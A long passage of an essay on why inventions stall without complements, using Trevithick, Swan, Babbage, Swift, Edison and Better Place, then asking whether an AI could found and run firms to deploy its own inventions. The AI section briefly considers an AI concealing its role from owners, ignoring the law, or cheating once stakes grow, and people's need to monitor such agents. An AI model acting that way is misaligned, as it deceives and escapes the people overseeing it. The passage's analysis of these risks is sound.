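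- The design has settled enough that the investment won't soon be obsolete. If it hasn't, the inventor should start with a small version or use general-purpose equipment.
- The inventor can pay for it and survive until the revenue arrives. If not, the alternatives are a partner, a minority stake or a licence.

An inventor who mainly wants to profit has a further reason to build or buy the complement if it is scarce and the invention is easy to copy. That reason doesn't apply if rivals can build the same complement faster or more cheaply.

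## Why did other inventors stall, or fail when they tried to build everything?

Boulton and Edison are famous partly because their attempts worked. Other inventors had sound designs that stalled. Richard Trevithick ran a steam locomotive in 1804 on rails that could not carry it, and Joseph Swan made electric lamps decades before anyone could use them. Charles Babbage never finished a calculating machine, though the British government spent more than £17,000 on it. Building the complements did not guarantee success either. It worked for the meat packer Gustavus Swift, but Edison lost a fortune on an iron-ore mill, and the electric-car company Better Place spent more than $850 million before it went bankrupt in 2013.

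### Trevithick's locomotive and the rails that broke

Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, used steam at a pressure high enough to drive a piston without a condenser. *Life of Richard Trevithick*, by his son Francis, put the engine's size and cost at a third of those of an equally powerful Watt engine. Trevithick's engine needed no stone foundations, so he could mount it on wheels.

Samuel Homfray, who owned the Penydarren ironworks in South Wales, was starting to build and sell these engines. According to Museum Wales' *Birth of the Railway Locomotive*, he paid for a locomotive because he hoped it would widen the market for them. On 21 February 1804 it pulled ten tons of iron and seventy men nearly ten miles along a tramroad to a canal. Museum Wales' *Richard Trevithick's steam locomotive* quotes Trevithick's report that it went at nearly five miles an hour and burned two hundredweight of coal.

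The tramroad had short plates of brittle cast iron, which Grace's Guide says were intended only for horse-drawn wagons. The locomotive had no springs, and IMechE's archive entry for a surviving piece of rail, *trevithick rail section*, gives the locomotive's weight as about 5 tonnes. Rees Jones, a fitter at the ironworks, recalled that it broke "a great many of the tram-plates". Within months the locomotive was driving machinery at the works, and horses were pulling the wagons again. The museum's 1981 replica also broke its rails.

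Stronger rails were nearly within reach, but paying for them was difficult. Wrought iron bends where cast iron snaps, and a colliery line at Tindale Fell in Cumbria was laid with wrought-iron bars in 1808. In the 1820s, rails that could carry a locomotive weighed 28 pounds a yard and cost £12 10s a ton. Two lines of rail along the 9¾ miles of tramroad would have taken about 34,300 yards, or 429 tons, and cost roughly £5,400 before laying. Trevithick and his two partners had received £1,250 in patent fees by November 1804 and had spent £1,097. Other ironworks also used the tramroad, so Homfray would probably have needed their agreement as well.

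The partners also had no workshops, so they relied on many separate makers to build the engines and trusted them to pay the patent fee. Some people refused to pay, including a man named Dixon, who claimed that the wording of Watt's patent protected him. In the year to February 1808, the patent made a profit of about £255, shared among four shareholders.

Still, the engine sold well for stationary use. Deptford dockyard ordered one for £750 in 1803, and another worked at the Tredegar ironworks until the 1850s. The engine was an autonomous innovation in a mill or mine, where the owner already had coal and something for it to drive, but a systemic innovation on wheels, because it then needed a new kind of track.

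### How the Stephensons got stronger rails

Tring Local History considers weak rails the main reason the locomotive made so little progress in the years after Trevithick gave it up. Demand was growing meanwhile, because the Napoleonic Wars had raised the price of fodder and made horses more expensive.

The remedy came from the line at Tindale Fell, where the owners had laid both wrought-iron and cast-iron rails. Their agent reported that the wrought-iron rails had not changed in eight years, while the cast-iron ones were breaking every day. Traffic hardened the surface of the wrought iron and protected it from the rust engineers had expected. Robert Stevenson, a Scottish engineer best known for his lighthouses, recommended wrought iron in a report of about 1818. George Stephenson, who built locomotives for a colliery near Newcastle, passed a copy to Michael Longridge of the Bedlington Ironworks.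 In 1820 Longridge's colleague John Birkinshaw patented a way to roll wrought-iron rails, generally in 15-foot lengths. Cast-iron rails were three or four feet long, so the new track had far fewer joints to jolt an engine.

Stephenson became engineer of the Stockton and Darlington Railway, a line in the north-east of England, soon after this. He shared a patent on a cast-iron rail, but he recommended Birkinshaw's wrought-iron rail instead. He reckoned wrought-iron rails could weigh half as much as cast-iron ones and be just as safe, and wrought iron cost much less than twice as much per ton. The directors were more cautious and decided to lay a third of the line in cast iron. They also tried both stone blocks and timber to support the rails, and later learned that stone was too rigid for locomotives.

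Bedlington delivered 1,200 tons of rail at £12 10s a ton, according to North East Museums, and the railway's shareholders paid the £15,000 total. In 1823 Stephenson and his son Robert opened a locomotive works in Newcastle with Longridge and Edward Pease, the railway's main promoter. The line opened in September 1825.

The Stephensons were system-builders who planned the route, the track and the engines together. But unlike Trevithick, they could use a rail material that someone else had tested for years, and they worked for a company that had its own capital and wanted a complete railway. Trevithick's backer, Homfray, had wanted to sell more engines and already had a tramroad that suited his horses.

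### Swan's wait for pumps and dynamos

Joseph Swan, a chemist in Newcastle, was making filaments from carbonised paper by about 1850. In 1860 he made one glow inside a glass vessel, but his pump left so much air inside that the carbon soon burned away. He powered it with batteries, which consumed zinc and acid and cost far more to run than a gaslight. Swan put the lamp aside and became known for his work in photography.

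Other people then supplied both missing complements for their own reasons. Sprengel invented his mercury pump for laboratory work, and the makers of arc lights improved the dynamo. Swan returned to the lamp in 1877 with Charles Stearn, who was skilled at producing a vacuum. They found that a hot carbon filament releases gas that spoils the vacuum, so they heated the filament with a current while the pump was still running. Swan showed a carbon lamp in public in the winter of 1878–79, several months before Edison's staff tested their cotton thread. But Swan's lamp used a thick carbon rod, whose low resistance made it unsuitable for lighting a city district. He changed to a treated cotton thread in 1880.

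The company Joseph Swan formed in 1881 made lamps and left power stations to others. Its early customers produced their own current. The industrialist William Armstrong used a stream on his estate. The Savoy Theatre in London, which opened that year with about 1,200 Swan lamps, used steam engines next door.

In 1860, Swan could hardly have built what he lacked, because he would have had to invent a better pump and a practical dynamo before selling any lamps. He lost little by waiting, because the people working on pumps and dynamos already had other uses for them, but the delay let Edison catch up. Edison's British company challenged Swan's over patents, and the two firms merged in 1883.

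Swan might not have done better by building power stations. Edison's associates opened a station at Holborn Viaduct in London in 1882, some months before Pearl Street. It ran at a loss and closed in 1886. An Act of 1882 also let local authorities buy out an electricity company after 21 years, which discouraged investors. Edison's system faced a harder market in London than in New York, and much of the difference was outside an inventor's control.

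### Babbage's unfinished engine

Charles Babbage, an English mathematician, wanted a machine to calculate and print the tables used by navigators and astronomers, because tables worked out by hand contained many errors. His difference engine relied on repeated addition. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 have gaps of 3, 5 and 7, each 2 more than the one before. A machine can add 2 to 7 to get the next gap, 9, and then add 9 to 16 to get the next square, 25. The same method works for more complicated formulas, with more levels of gaps.

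The government began funding the engine in 1823. Babbage hired Joseph Clement, one of the best toolmakers in London, to build it. The design called for about 25,000 parts, many of them almost identical, and Clement had to develop special tools to make them. In 1832 he assembled a small section, which worked.

The next year the two men quarrelled about money and about moving the work to a new building near Babbage's house. Clement stopped work and kept the specialised tools, as the custom of his trade allowed. This was a form of hold-up, since the government had paid for the tools but didn't control them. Babbage then began to design the analytical engine, a far more general machine that could follow a program. That made ministers less willing to spend more on the old design, and they abandoned it in 1842.

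The section that worked in 1832 is evidence that the workshops of Babbage's day could make parts accurately enough, though many people have assumed they could not. So is the Science Museum's reconstruction of a later, simpler Babbage design. The museum completed the calculating part in 1991, with parts no more accurate than Babbage could have obtained. In Sweden, Georg and Edvard Scheutz finished a simpler difference engine of their own in 1853.

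Babbage had funding, and most of the manufacturing problem could be solved, but even a finished engine might have found very few customers. The Scheutz engine found few buyers besides an observatory in Albany, New York, and the British government, which got one each. Clerks could already calculate tables, though slowly, and a correct table had to be calculated only once because anyone could reprint it.

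### Swift's refrigerated beef

In the 1870s, American railways carried live cattle from the Midwest to eastern cities, where local butchers slaughtered them. More than half of an animal's weight is inedible, and some cattle lost weight or died on the way. Gustavus Swift, a Massachusetts butcher who had moved to Chicago, wanted to slaughter the cattle there and send only the meat.

He started with a cheap winter trial, sending a few shipments of meat to New York in ten ordinary boxcars with their doors removed. The cold air kept the meat fresh, but the method was useless for most of the year. In 1878 he hired an engineer, Andrew Chase, to design an insulated car with ice at the top. The chilled air sank over the meat, which workers packed tightly on the floor to stop the load from shifting on bends.

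The main eastern railways refused to build the cars. They earned money carrying live animals and had invested in cattle cars, pens and feeding yards, which Swift's plan would have made less valuable. Swift ordered cars at his own expense and shipped on the Grand Trunk, a railway with a longer route through Canada and very little cattle business to lose. The first cars arrived in 1880. Within about a year he had nearly 200 and was sending about 3,000 carcasses a week to Boston.

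The cars needed fresh ice on the journey, so Swift set up stations along the route and secured winter ice from northern lakes. At the other end he opened branch houses, each with a cold store and a sales office. Eastern butchers organised against western meat, and he won some of them over by making them partners.

Swift covered all four items on the checklist, but his task was smaller than it looks. The track, the ice trade and the Chicago stockyards already existed, and people in Boston already ate beef. He needed only one railway to cooperate, and he found one with no reason to refuse. He could also start with a few rail cars and add more as the meat sold.

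His control did not last long. The Chicago packer Philip Armour started his own line of refrigerated cars in 1883 and had more than 12,000 by 1900. As with lighting, the method spread far beyond its first builder's own business.

### Edison's iron-ore mill

In the 1880s, blast furnaces in the eastern United States were running short of good local ore and losing business to mills nearer Michigan's rich deposits. Edison planned to crush the east's plentiful low-grade rock to powder and let it fall past magnets, which would pull the grains of iron ore to one side.

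Edison had already tried this on black sand from beaches. IEEE-USA InSight reports that his crew produced over seven tons of iron powder a day, but most furnaces couldn't use powder and he closed the business. In 1887 he applied for five new patents on the process. Invention & Technology's *Thomas Edison, Failure* reports that mining experts doubted he could crush enough rock, and that a trade magazine called the plan "Edison's Folly".

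Edison and his investors began to build at Ogdensburg, New Jersey, in 1889. He put in more than a million dollars for just over half the stock and offered to personally guarantee the company's debts. In his *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to Samuel J Ritchie*, written that November about ores in Canada, he estimated that crushing and separating would cost 62 cents per ton of rock. At Ogdensburg, about four tons of rock yielded one ton of concentrate. At that ratio, his estimate comes to $2.48 per ton of concentrate, before the costs of quarrying the rock and making the powdered concentrate usable.

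Edison designed nearly all the special machinery himself, since nobody sold machines large or efficient enough. Dyer and Martin's *Edison, His Life and Inventions* describes a pair of crushing rolls that weighed 130 tons with their frame and could break five-ton boulders in seconds. The best dryer on the market handled 20 tons an hour, so Edison built one that handled 300. When mechanics would not stay in such a remote place, he built fifty houses with running water and electric light, and more than 650 people applied within three days.

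The first full trial, in 1891, failed. Dust got into everything, conveyors jammed and bearings wore out within hours. A new crushing house began to lean on its first day, and accidents killed at least nine workers. The ore also contained too much phosphorus, which makes steel brittle, and the powdered ore blew out of railway wagons and furnace chimneys. After testing many glues, Edison found a way to press the powder into hard briquettes. In an 1897 trial at the Crane Iron Works in Pennsylvania, the furnace made about 139 tons of iron a day on briquettes alone, compared with 100 to 110 on its usual ore.

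By the summer of 1898 Edison's mill was running dependably and shipping a thousand tons a day, but the price of ore had collapsed. Miners in Minnesota's Mesabi Range could scoop up rich ore that needed no crushing or separating. Invention & Technology gives Edison's lowest production cost as $4.75 a ton.

| Price of ore per ton | Edison's profit or loss per ton | Result at 1,000 tons a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
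| $6.50, the most he had hoped to get | $1.75 profit | $1,750 profit |
| $3.50, about what he was offered | $1.25 loss | $1,250 loss |
| $3.00, the top price of Mesabi ore in 1899 | $1.75 loss | $1,750 loss |

Edison closed the mill after the 1899 season. The venture had cost nearly $3 million. Even at $6.50 a ton, he would have had to sell about 1.7 million tons to recover that sum, which would have taken almost six years at 300 working days a year.

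Dyer, who was Edison's lawyer, and Martin are too generous when they blame the failure on circumstances beyond Edison's control. They place the discovery of the Mesabi ore only a year or two before he finished his work, but mines there were shipping ore by 1892, and he spent another $250,000 on rebuilding from 1896. Invention & Technology argues that refining poor ore in the east would always have cost more than bringing in rich ore from elsewhere. This seems closer to the truth, although it was less obvious in 1889, when ore sold for close to $7 a ton.

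Ogdensburg differs from the stalled inventions because Edison did supply the missing complements. Critics had expected him to need at least ten tons of rock for each ton of usable product, but he needed only about four. However, the shortage that made his invention valuable ended while he was still building. He later used what he had learned about crushing rock to start a cement business, whose profits paid off much of the debt.

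### Better Place and battery swapping

Shai Agassi, a former executive at the software company SAP, founded Better Place in 2007 to deal with the expensive batteries and short range of electric cars. Drivers would buy the car and pay a subscription for the battery, which Better Place would own. They could charge it at home or work, and on longer trips a machine in a swapping station would replace the empty battery with a full one in a few minutes.

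Better Place's plan required cars with removable batteries, a stock of spare batteries, stations all over the country, software to manage them and drivers willing to sign up. Renault agreed to make a suitable car, the Fluence Z.E., which had an official range of 185 km. The company began in Israel, a small country with expensive petrol, and was also active in Denmark and several other places.

Customers in Israel received their first cars in 2012, and Better Place filed for bankruptcy in May 2013. It had spent more than $850 million and put fewer than 1,000 cars on Israeli roads. Including a few hundred more in Denmark, it spent well over half a million dollars per car. Explanations for the failure include poor management, pilot projects in too many countries, the high cost of the network and far fewer customers than Agassi had forecast. The swapping stations were built for the Fluence and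 worth almost nothing without it, and the liquidators eventually sold the remaining assets for about $450,000.

Most of these causes result from the order in which the company had to spend money. A driver gains little from one swapping station, so Better Place had to build a network before it could learn whether people wanted the service. Renault's rivals had no reason to redesign their cars for a network with so few users, and Better Place could not make them take part.

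The shortage it was trying to fix also eased, as Edison's ore shortage had. In 2012 Tesla introduced a car that could travel more than 400 km on one charge and opened its first fast-charging stations. A driver with a larger battery and access to a fast charger has much less need to swap batteries.

Battery swapping itself was technically sound. The Chinese carmaker Nio has since built more than two thousand swapping stations, and it makes the cars that use them. Gogoro runs a large network for electric scooters in Taiwan. But Ample, a San Francisco company that raised $160 million in 2021 to offer battery swapping, went into liquidation in 2026. Controlling both cars and stations probably helps Nio, but the company still has to pay for a very large network, so its example doesn't prove that Better Place would have made money by building its own cars.

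### Why famous successes are a poor guide to the odds

Suppose 100 inventors each try to build every complement their invention lacks, and 5 succeed. If historians write only about those 5, readers will learn that this approach can work, but not how often it fails. An inventor who judged the odds from these histories would expect to succeed nearly every time, when the real chance is 5 per cent.

The same selection effect can make a useless habit look like the cause of success. Suppose 80 of the 100 staked their entire fortune, including 4 of the 5 who succeeded.

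| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staked everything | 4 | 76 | 5 per cent |
| Held something back | 1 | 19 | 5 per cent |

Staking everything made no difference here, but you have to count the failures to see that. Four of the five successful inventors staked everything, so someone who read only the success stories might conclude that it was necessary.

A 5 per cent chance of success can still be worth taking. If each attempt costs £1 million, a success has to return £20 million for the attempts to break even on average. An investor who backs many inventors could accept those odds, but an inventor with only enough money for one attempt would probably be ruined, even if society gained from the few successes.

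Historians overlook failures, even those of famous people. Invention & Technology notes that most of Edison's early biographers paid little attention to Ogdensburg, although he spent about ten years on it. An unknown inventor who ran out of money would have left far fewer records. Even the history of Watt's engine includes a failed attempt, since Roebuck went bankrupt before Boulton took up the engine.

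The failures described here are not a fair sample either, because people remember Edison's mill and Better Place for how much money they lost. Comparing them with the successes can't show how often such ventures fail. To measure that, researchers would have to list ventures of this kind when they began and then follow all of them.

### What separated the successes from the failures

| Case | Main things missing | Within known technique? | Demand at the price the builder needed |
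| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watt's engine | Accurate cylinders, capital, time on the patent | Yes, from 1774 | Strong where coal was expensive |
| Edison's lighting | Lamp, mains, meters, factories, trained workers | Nearly all | Proven by gas |
| Swift's beef | Cold cars, ice stations, depots | Yes | Proven |
| The Stephensons' railway | Strong track, locomotive works | Yes, by 1820 | Proven by horse-drawn lines |
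| Trevithick's locomotive | Strong track, capital, workshops | Nearly | Uncertain |
| Swan's lamp in 1860 | Good vacuum, cheap current | No | Proven by gas, but at a much lower price |
| Babbage's engine | Special tools, a settled design, buyers | Nearly | Weak |
| Edison's ore mill | Crushing machinery, briquettes | Yes, after years of work | Strong at first, then gone |
| Better Place | Stations, compatible cars, subscribers | Yes | Unproven |

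The number of missing complements does not distinguish the inventors who succeeded from those who stalled or failed. Edison's lighting system needed more new parts than almost any other case, and it worked. Each extra part raises the risk that something will be delayed, but Edison and Swift controlled most of the parts they needed.

Known technique matters more. Nobody in the table succeeded while a necessary part was still far beyond what people could make, and Swan was sensible to stop in 1860. But known technique isn't enough, because Better Place and the finished ore mill both worked as machines and still failed.

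Demand separates the groups best, if it means demand at a price that covers the builder's costs. American steelmakers wanted iron ore in 1899, but not at $4.75 a ton. Edison's advantage at Ogdensburg depended on rich ore staying scarce, and Better Place's depended on batteries staying small and expensive. Swift's advantage was safer because it came from not paying to ship the inedible parts of a cow, and no new discovery was likely to make those worth shipping.

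Some builders could also test demand before spending much. Swift began with ten boxcars, and Boulton and Watt could sell one engine at a time. By contrast, the ore mill had to process huge quantities of rock before it had any chance of making a profit, and a swapping network had to cover a whole country. Pearl Street doesn't fit this pattern well, because it cost more than half a million dollars before it earned anything. Edison was selling isolated plants in the meantime, though.

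Luck also played a part. Edison based his price for light on the gas burners of 1880, just as he later planned his mill around the ore prices of the late 1880s. The much more efficient Welsbach gas mantle became a serious competitor only in the 1890s, when electric lighting was already well established. If it had arrived ten years earlier, Pearl Street might have failed as the mill at Ogdensburg did.

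## Could an AI system do what these builders did?

The argument that an AI could get its own inventions into use has five steps:

1. Many inventions stall because complements are missing.
2. One organisation can sometimes supply those complements.
3. The builder's scarce contribution was design, calculation, persuasion and coordination.
4. A sufficiently capable AI could do all of that, and could also obtain money, legal standing and labour.
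5. So an AI's inventions would not have to wait for society to absorb them.

The history of Boulton, Edison and their less fortunate contemporaries supports the first two steps, though less strongly than the famous cases suggest. The third step is incomplete, and most of the disagreement is about the fourth and fifth.

### Picking the right inventions

Watt's engine and Trevithick's locomotive did stall because they lacked complements. But an invention may also sit unused because nobody wants it at its price. Edison's ore mill had all its machinery working by 1898 and still lost money on every ton. An AI that supplied complements to inventions like that would also lose money. A defender of the argument can reply that a capable AI would check demand first, which costs far less than building.

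The second step contains the word "sometimes", and nobody knows how often that is. In the earlier example, each attempt costs £1 million and 5 per cent succeed, so each success has to return £20 million to break even. Suppose £300,000 of each attempt pays for design and management, and an AI does that work for almost nothing. The break-even return falls to £14 million. If the AI instead chose projects well enough to double the success rate, at the original cost, it would fall to £10 million. With both improvements it would be £7 million. On these made-up figures, choosing projects better lowers the break-even return more than cheaper planning does. Even with the cheaper planning, someone still has to fund the remaining £700,000 of each attempt.

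### What the builders contributed

The builders did much of their work on paper or in conversation, including Watt's drawings, Upton's calculations and Boulton's letters to bankers. An AI could plausibly do much of this.

The builders also risked their own fortunes. An AI can draft a loan guarantee, but the guarantee is worthless unless somebody has assets to back it. The third step leaves out both this backing and the hand skill of the Soho workmen, which Boulton's letters could not replace.

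The best reply is that much of what these builders needed is easier to buy now. Boulton had no venture capital industry to approach, and if Langlois is right, markets now supply much of what Edison had to organise. In that case, a good plan may be scarcer than the money to carry it out.

An AI that coordinated well might not need a group of companies like Edison's, though. If AI makes it easy to draft contracts, compare suppliers and chase late deliveries, an inventor has less reason to own the factories.

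### Could an AI do the work?

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sets a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The system must be able to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human help. He thought existing AI was nowhere near this. If people were like current AI, he writes, we could do narrow parts of running a company, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together.

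Byrnes doubts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will ever pass the test. He expects that a different kind of AI, which learns more like a brain, will pass it, probably within 5 to 25 years. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance disagree and think language models are on a continuous path to far more capable systems. The fourth step doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only that some kind of AI passes the test. Trials in which AI agents run small shops are better evidence about present systems than either side's predictions.

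Byrnes thinks this is possible because humans do it. About eight billion people share roughly one brain design. Evolution did not adapt that design to factories, yet a person who wants to learn industrial design can learn it. Byrnes expects the same of AGI, so nobody would need to run a development project to adapt it to each new job.

Byrnes thinks AGI will be more like an educated, enterprising immigrant than like a new technology. Such an immigrant can look for opportunities and start work within months, and nobody has to redesign the economy first. Someone who thinks of AI as a new technology will instead expect the economy to take decades to absorb it.

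The comparison is good, but it exposes a weakness in the argument. A newcomer can find casual work in a week, but very few run a trading desk at a large bank within a year, and those few usually arrive with a reputation. Boulton and Edison needed people to trust them with large sums of money and with streets they didn't own, which is much closer to running a trading desk than to doing casual work.

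The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt in 2008, in blog posts collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He imagined a company called UberTool that asks a venture capitalist for money. The company has found a set of tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself and repeat the cycle until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, at most three such bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed the world's economic growth rate.

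Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson argues that most tools need thousands of small insights in addition to a few big ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He concludes that Engelbart's problem was not a few missing insights, and that seeing a demonstration of modern software would not have helped him much.

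Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who debated Hanson, answered that the important difference is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's software made his programmers somewhat more productive but no cleverer, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be changing the system that does the design work.

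Yudkowsky's reply is about research, and it applies less to getting inventions into use. Thousands of AI copies could perhaps make many of the small discoveries that Engelbart's team was too small to make. They would still miss whatever shows up only in use, such as the rigidity of the Stockton and Darlington Railway's stone blocks.

### A company that uses AI as designer and manager

The fourth step also includes the claim that an AI could obtain money, legal standing and labour. How hard that is depends on who owns the business.

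In the simplest version, people own and run a company, and AI designs its products, plans production and handles suppliers. This requires no change in the law. The company owns the property, signs the contracts and pays for the AI's mistakes. Banks lend against its assets and record, as they would for any other company. The company also employs the workers in the ordinary way, even if software draws up their schedules.

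The limit here is the time people need to check the AI's work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, summarises a paper by researchers at MIT, Washington University and UCLA on an economy in which machines do most of the work. The researchers conclude that how well people can control and benefit from such an economy will depend on how well they monitor and verify their AI agents. A company loses most of the speed it could gain from AI if it checks every drawing and payment, but if it checks almost nothing, it may discover an error only after it has built the factory.

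### An AI that runs a firm for human owners

In the second version, people own the firm but leave its decisions to the AI. Company law makes this difficult, because a British company must have at least one human director, and Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be human. A person therefore has to formally approve the AI's decisions and take responsibility for them.

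Patents are another obstacle. Courts in Britain and the United States have held that only a human can be named as the inventor on a patent. If an AI conceived an invention entirely by itself, its owners might be unable to patent it, and so would lack the kind of protection that Parliament gave Watt. They would then have to rely on secrecy or on control of scarce complements, which would give them more reason to build those complements themselves.

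A bank has to know who owns or controls the firm, and it would probably want a guarantee from those people. It would also worry about losing access to the AI, just as Boulton's bankers wanted a hold on Watt. The AI's developer might withdraw it or replace it with a version that behaved differently.

Employees might well accept instructions from an AI if the pay were good, but they would still need an employer they could sue and a person to handle complaints. The owners would bear the losses from decisions they might not understand.

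### An AI acting on its own account

In the third version, no person is entitled to the profits or responsible for the debts. Existing law doesn't really provide for this. An AI can't own property or make a contract in its own right, so any money it earned would legally belong to someone else. A bank would have no owner to identify, and an unpaid worker would have no employer to sue.

Legislators could change this by creating a new kind of legal person, as they once did for companies. Otherwise, the AI would depend on people who agreed to hold property and sign contracts for it. Those people would have legal control, which would turn the arrangement back into the second version. If the AI hid its role, everything it had built would be at risk once someone found out.

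An AI that did not care about the law would face fewer restrictions, which is what worries people like Byrnes. But that is a separate argument, and Boulton and Edison are poor evidence for it because they needed the consent of customers, lenders and public bodies, and relied on courts to enforce their contracts.

### Earning, borrowing or avoiding trust

An AI could build a reputation for reliably completing one type of contract much faster than a person could. Suppose it completes 300 similar contracts without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so a lender could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 per cent. A builder might need a whole career to complete 300 contracts, but several hundred copies of an AI could do it in weeks.

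The calculation assumes that the next contract is like the previous ones. Copies of one AI share the same faults, so a situation that confuses one may confuse them all at once. Good behaviour on small jobs is also weak evidence of how the AI will behave on a job large enough to make cheating worthwhile. The record belongs to one version of the AI, whereas Edison's investors, who backed him in 1878 because of his telegraph inventions, knew that the same man would be working on the lamp.

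A human partner can provide the trust that an AI lacks, as Boulton did for Watt in return for two thirds of the profits. An AI's partner would want a similar reward and enough control to limit the risk, so the AI could move only as fast as its partner was willing to go. This second version is the closest to what happened in Birmingham.

An AI-run firm could avoid the need for some trust by charging only for results, as Boulton and Watt did, or by letting people try the product before paying, as Edison did. Its customers would then not need to form any opinion of AI. It could also start small, as Swift did with his boxcars. But these methods work best with customers and don't help much with a lender who has to pay for the first power station.

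Public permission is even harder to get. Watt needed an Act of Parliament and Edison needed New York's aldermen. An AI could write an excellent petition, but legislators answer to voters, and established businesses will resist strongly, as mine owners and gas companies did. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen expects the winners from AI to be people who take the initiative and learn how AI agents work, and those most at risk to be Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners. If he is right, an AI builder would have to deal with many of the people its success would hurt, because they work in the firms that arrange loans, draft contracts and advise boards.

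The AI could choose inventions that need no special permission. Boulton and Watt's engines mostly needed none once the two men had the patent. Choosing this way would rule out new power lines, railways and most medicines.

### Why a capable AI might still have to wait

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known critics of the fifth step. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate progress in AI methods from the products people build with them and from the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change, so they expect AI's large economic effects to take decades.

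Byrnes describes three views of how AI will become useful in, say, a particular kind of industrial design. The first is that humans will have to do a lot of development work beforehand. Researchers who expect language models to become AGI hold the second, that AIs will eventually do that work for us. Byrnes holds the third, that nobody will need to do it, because an AGI will work out the job for itself, as a new employee does.

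That is a strong reply if the obstacle is fitting the AI to the job, but it doesn't address the other half of the problem, fitting the customer to the invention. For example, a port without cranes can't handle containers, however brilliant the new employee is.

*AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) uses a mathematical model to explain why a good AI can be of little use in an organisation that hasn't changed around it. A shop decides which product to recommend to each customer and what to keep in stock. Without AI, it recommends its most popular product to everybody, so the person who orders stock knows what to buy. With AI, the recommendations are better but vary from customer to customer. If nobody tells the person ordering stock what the AI will recommend, the shop will often recommend things it doesn't have.

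The result depends on how closely the two decisions are linked. Suppose the popular product is right for half of all customers. In a loosely linked shop, a right recommendation is worth £3, and having the recommended product in stock is worth another £1 even if the recommendation is wrong. In a tightly linked shop, the customer is worth £6 if both decisions are right and nothing otherwise. The average value of a customer is then:

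| | Loosely linked shop | Tightly linked shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | £2.50 | £3.00 |
| AI, but the stock buyer doesn't know what it recommends | £3.50 | £3.00 |
| AI, and the stock buyer knows | £4.00 | £6.00 |

In the tightly linked shop, AI adds nothing by itself, but AI and better communication together double the value of a customer. Agrawal and colleagues mention Amazon as a loosely linked business, since people may buy a convenient product even if it isn't their best match. Stitch Fix, which mails clothes that customers can return, is tightly linked.

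Sceptics can use this model to explain why adoption is slow, because most firms would have to reorganise first. But it also supports the other side, because a new company that designs both decisions together has no old habits to change and gains the most from AI. Edison had the same advantage when he designed his lamp and his mains to suit each other. The model treats AI as a tool for making predictions and assumes that everyone in the firm wants the same thing, so we can't use it to judge how well an AI would manage the reorganisation.

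### How much time could better thinking save?

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that speeding up one part of a task helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project and AI makes it *k* times faster, then:

New time = old time × (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*)

Suppose a project takes ten years, with four spent thinking and six spent building, testing and waiting for permission. Thinking ten times as fast would cut the total to 6.4 years, and even infinitely fast thinking would leave six. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay about a fictional room that gives people extra time to think, finds surprisingly few uses for the room, partly for this reason. It is more optimistic about AI because most of the room's other drawbacks, such as the penalties for the person inside, would not apply or could be reduced.

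An AI might have saved up to a year on Edison's Pearl Street station by choosing carbon for the lamps at once. Edison opened the station four years after his first announcement, and he spent about the first thirteen months on platinum lamps before he turned to carbon. However, he also used that time to improve his vacuum pumps and dynamo. Nor could an AI have prevented the delay in the winter of 1881, when frozen streets stopped the digging.

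Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He accepts that slow experiments, missing data and human institutions would at first hold back even a very intelligent AI. He expects the AI to find ways around them over time, for example by using cells in a dish to learn what once required tests on live animals. In terms of Amdahl's law, he expects better thinking to shorten the six years as well as the four.

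Edison reduced what he had to build by fitting his lamps to existing gas fixtures. An AI that could search thousands of designs might often find one that needs fewer complements. People who concentrate on building whatever is missing can easily overlook this option.

### Growth models that assume the hard part

Some economists and forecasters expect all these delays to disappear eventually. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, growth then follows the supply of computing, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. This is a long-run result, so an invention could still be delayed by five years or fifty.

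In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), Byrnes concludes that AGI would make the economy grow by far more than 100 per cent a year. Economists usually believe that extra workers will find something useful to do, so a larger population doesn't make labour worthless. They also believe that manufactured goods get cheaper as factories make more of them. AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured good. If it is expensive, firms will rush to make more of it, and if it is cheap, AI entrepreneurs will rush to find new uses for it. The resulting growth would contradict a third belief, that economies never grow that fast, and Byrnes thinks economists will have to give up one of the three.

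His reasoning assumes free markets and the rule of law, which he calls highly dubious assumptions in a world with AGI. It also assumes that AI entrepreneurs put their ideas to use about as fast as factories can produce more AI. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate about explosive growth, also assumes AI that can already run companies. These arguments show how much would follow if the fourth step were true, but they are not evidence for it.

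The fifth step is too strong. An AI builder could shorten some waits, and could avoid others by choosing its inventions and designs carefully. It would still have to wait for permission, physical construction and evidence that takes years to collect.

### From getting inventions used to dominating rivals

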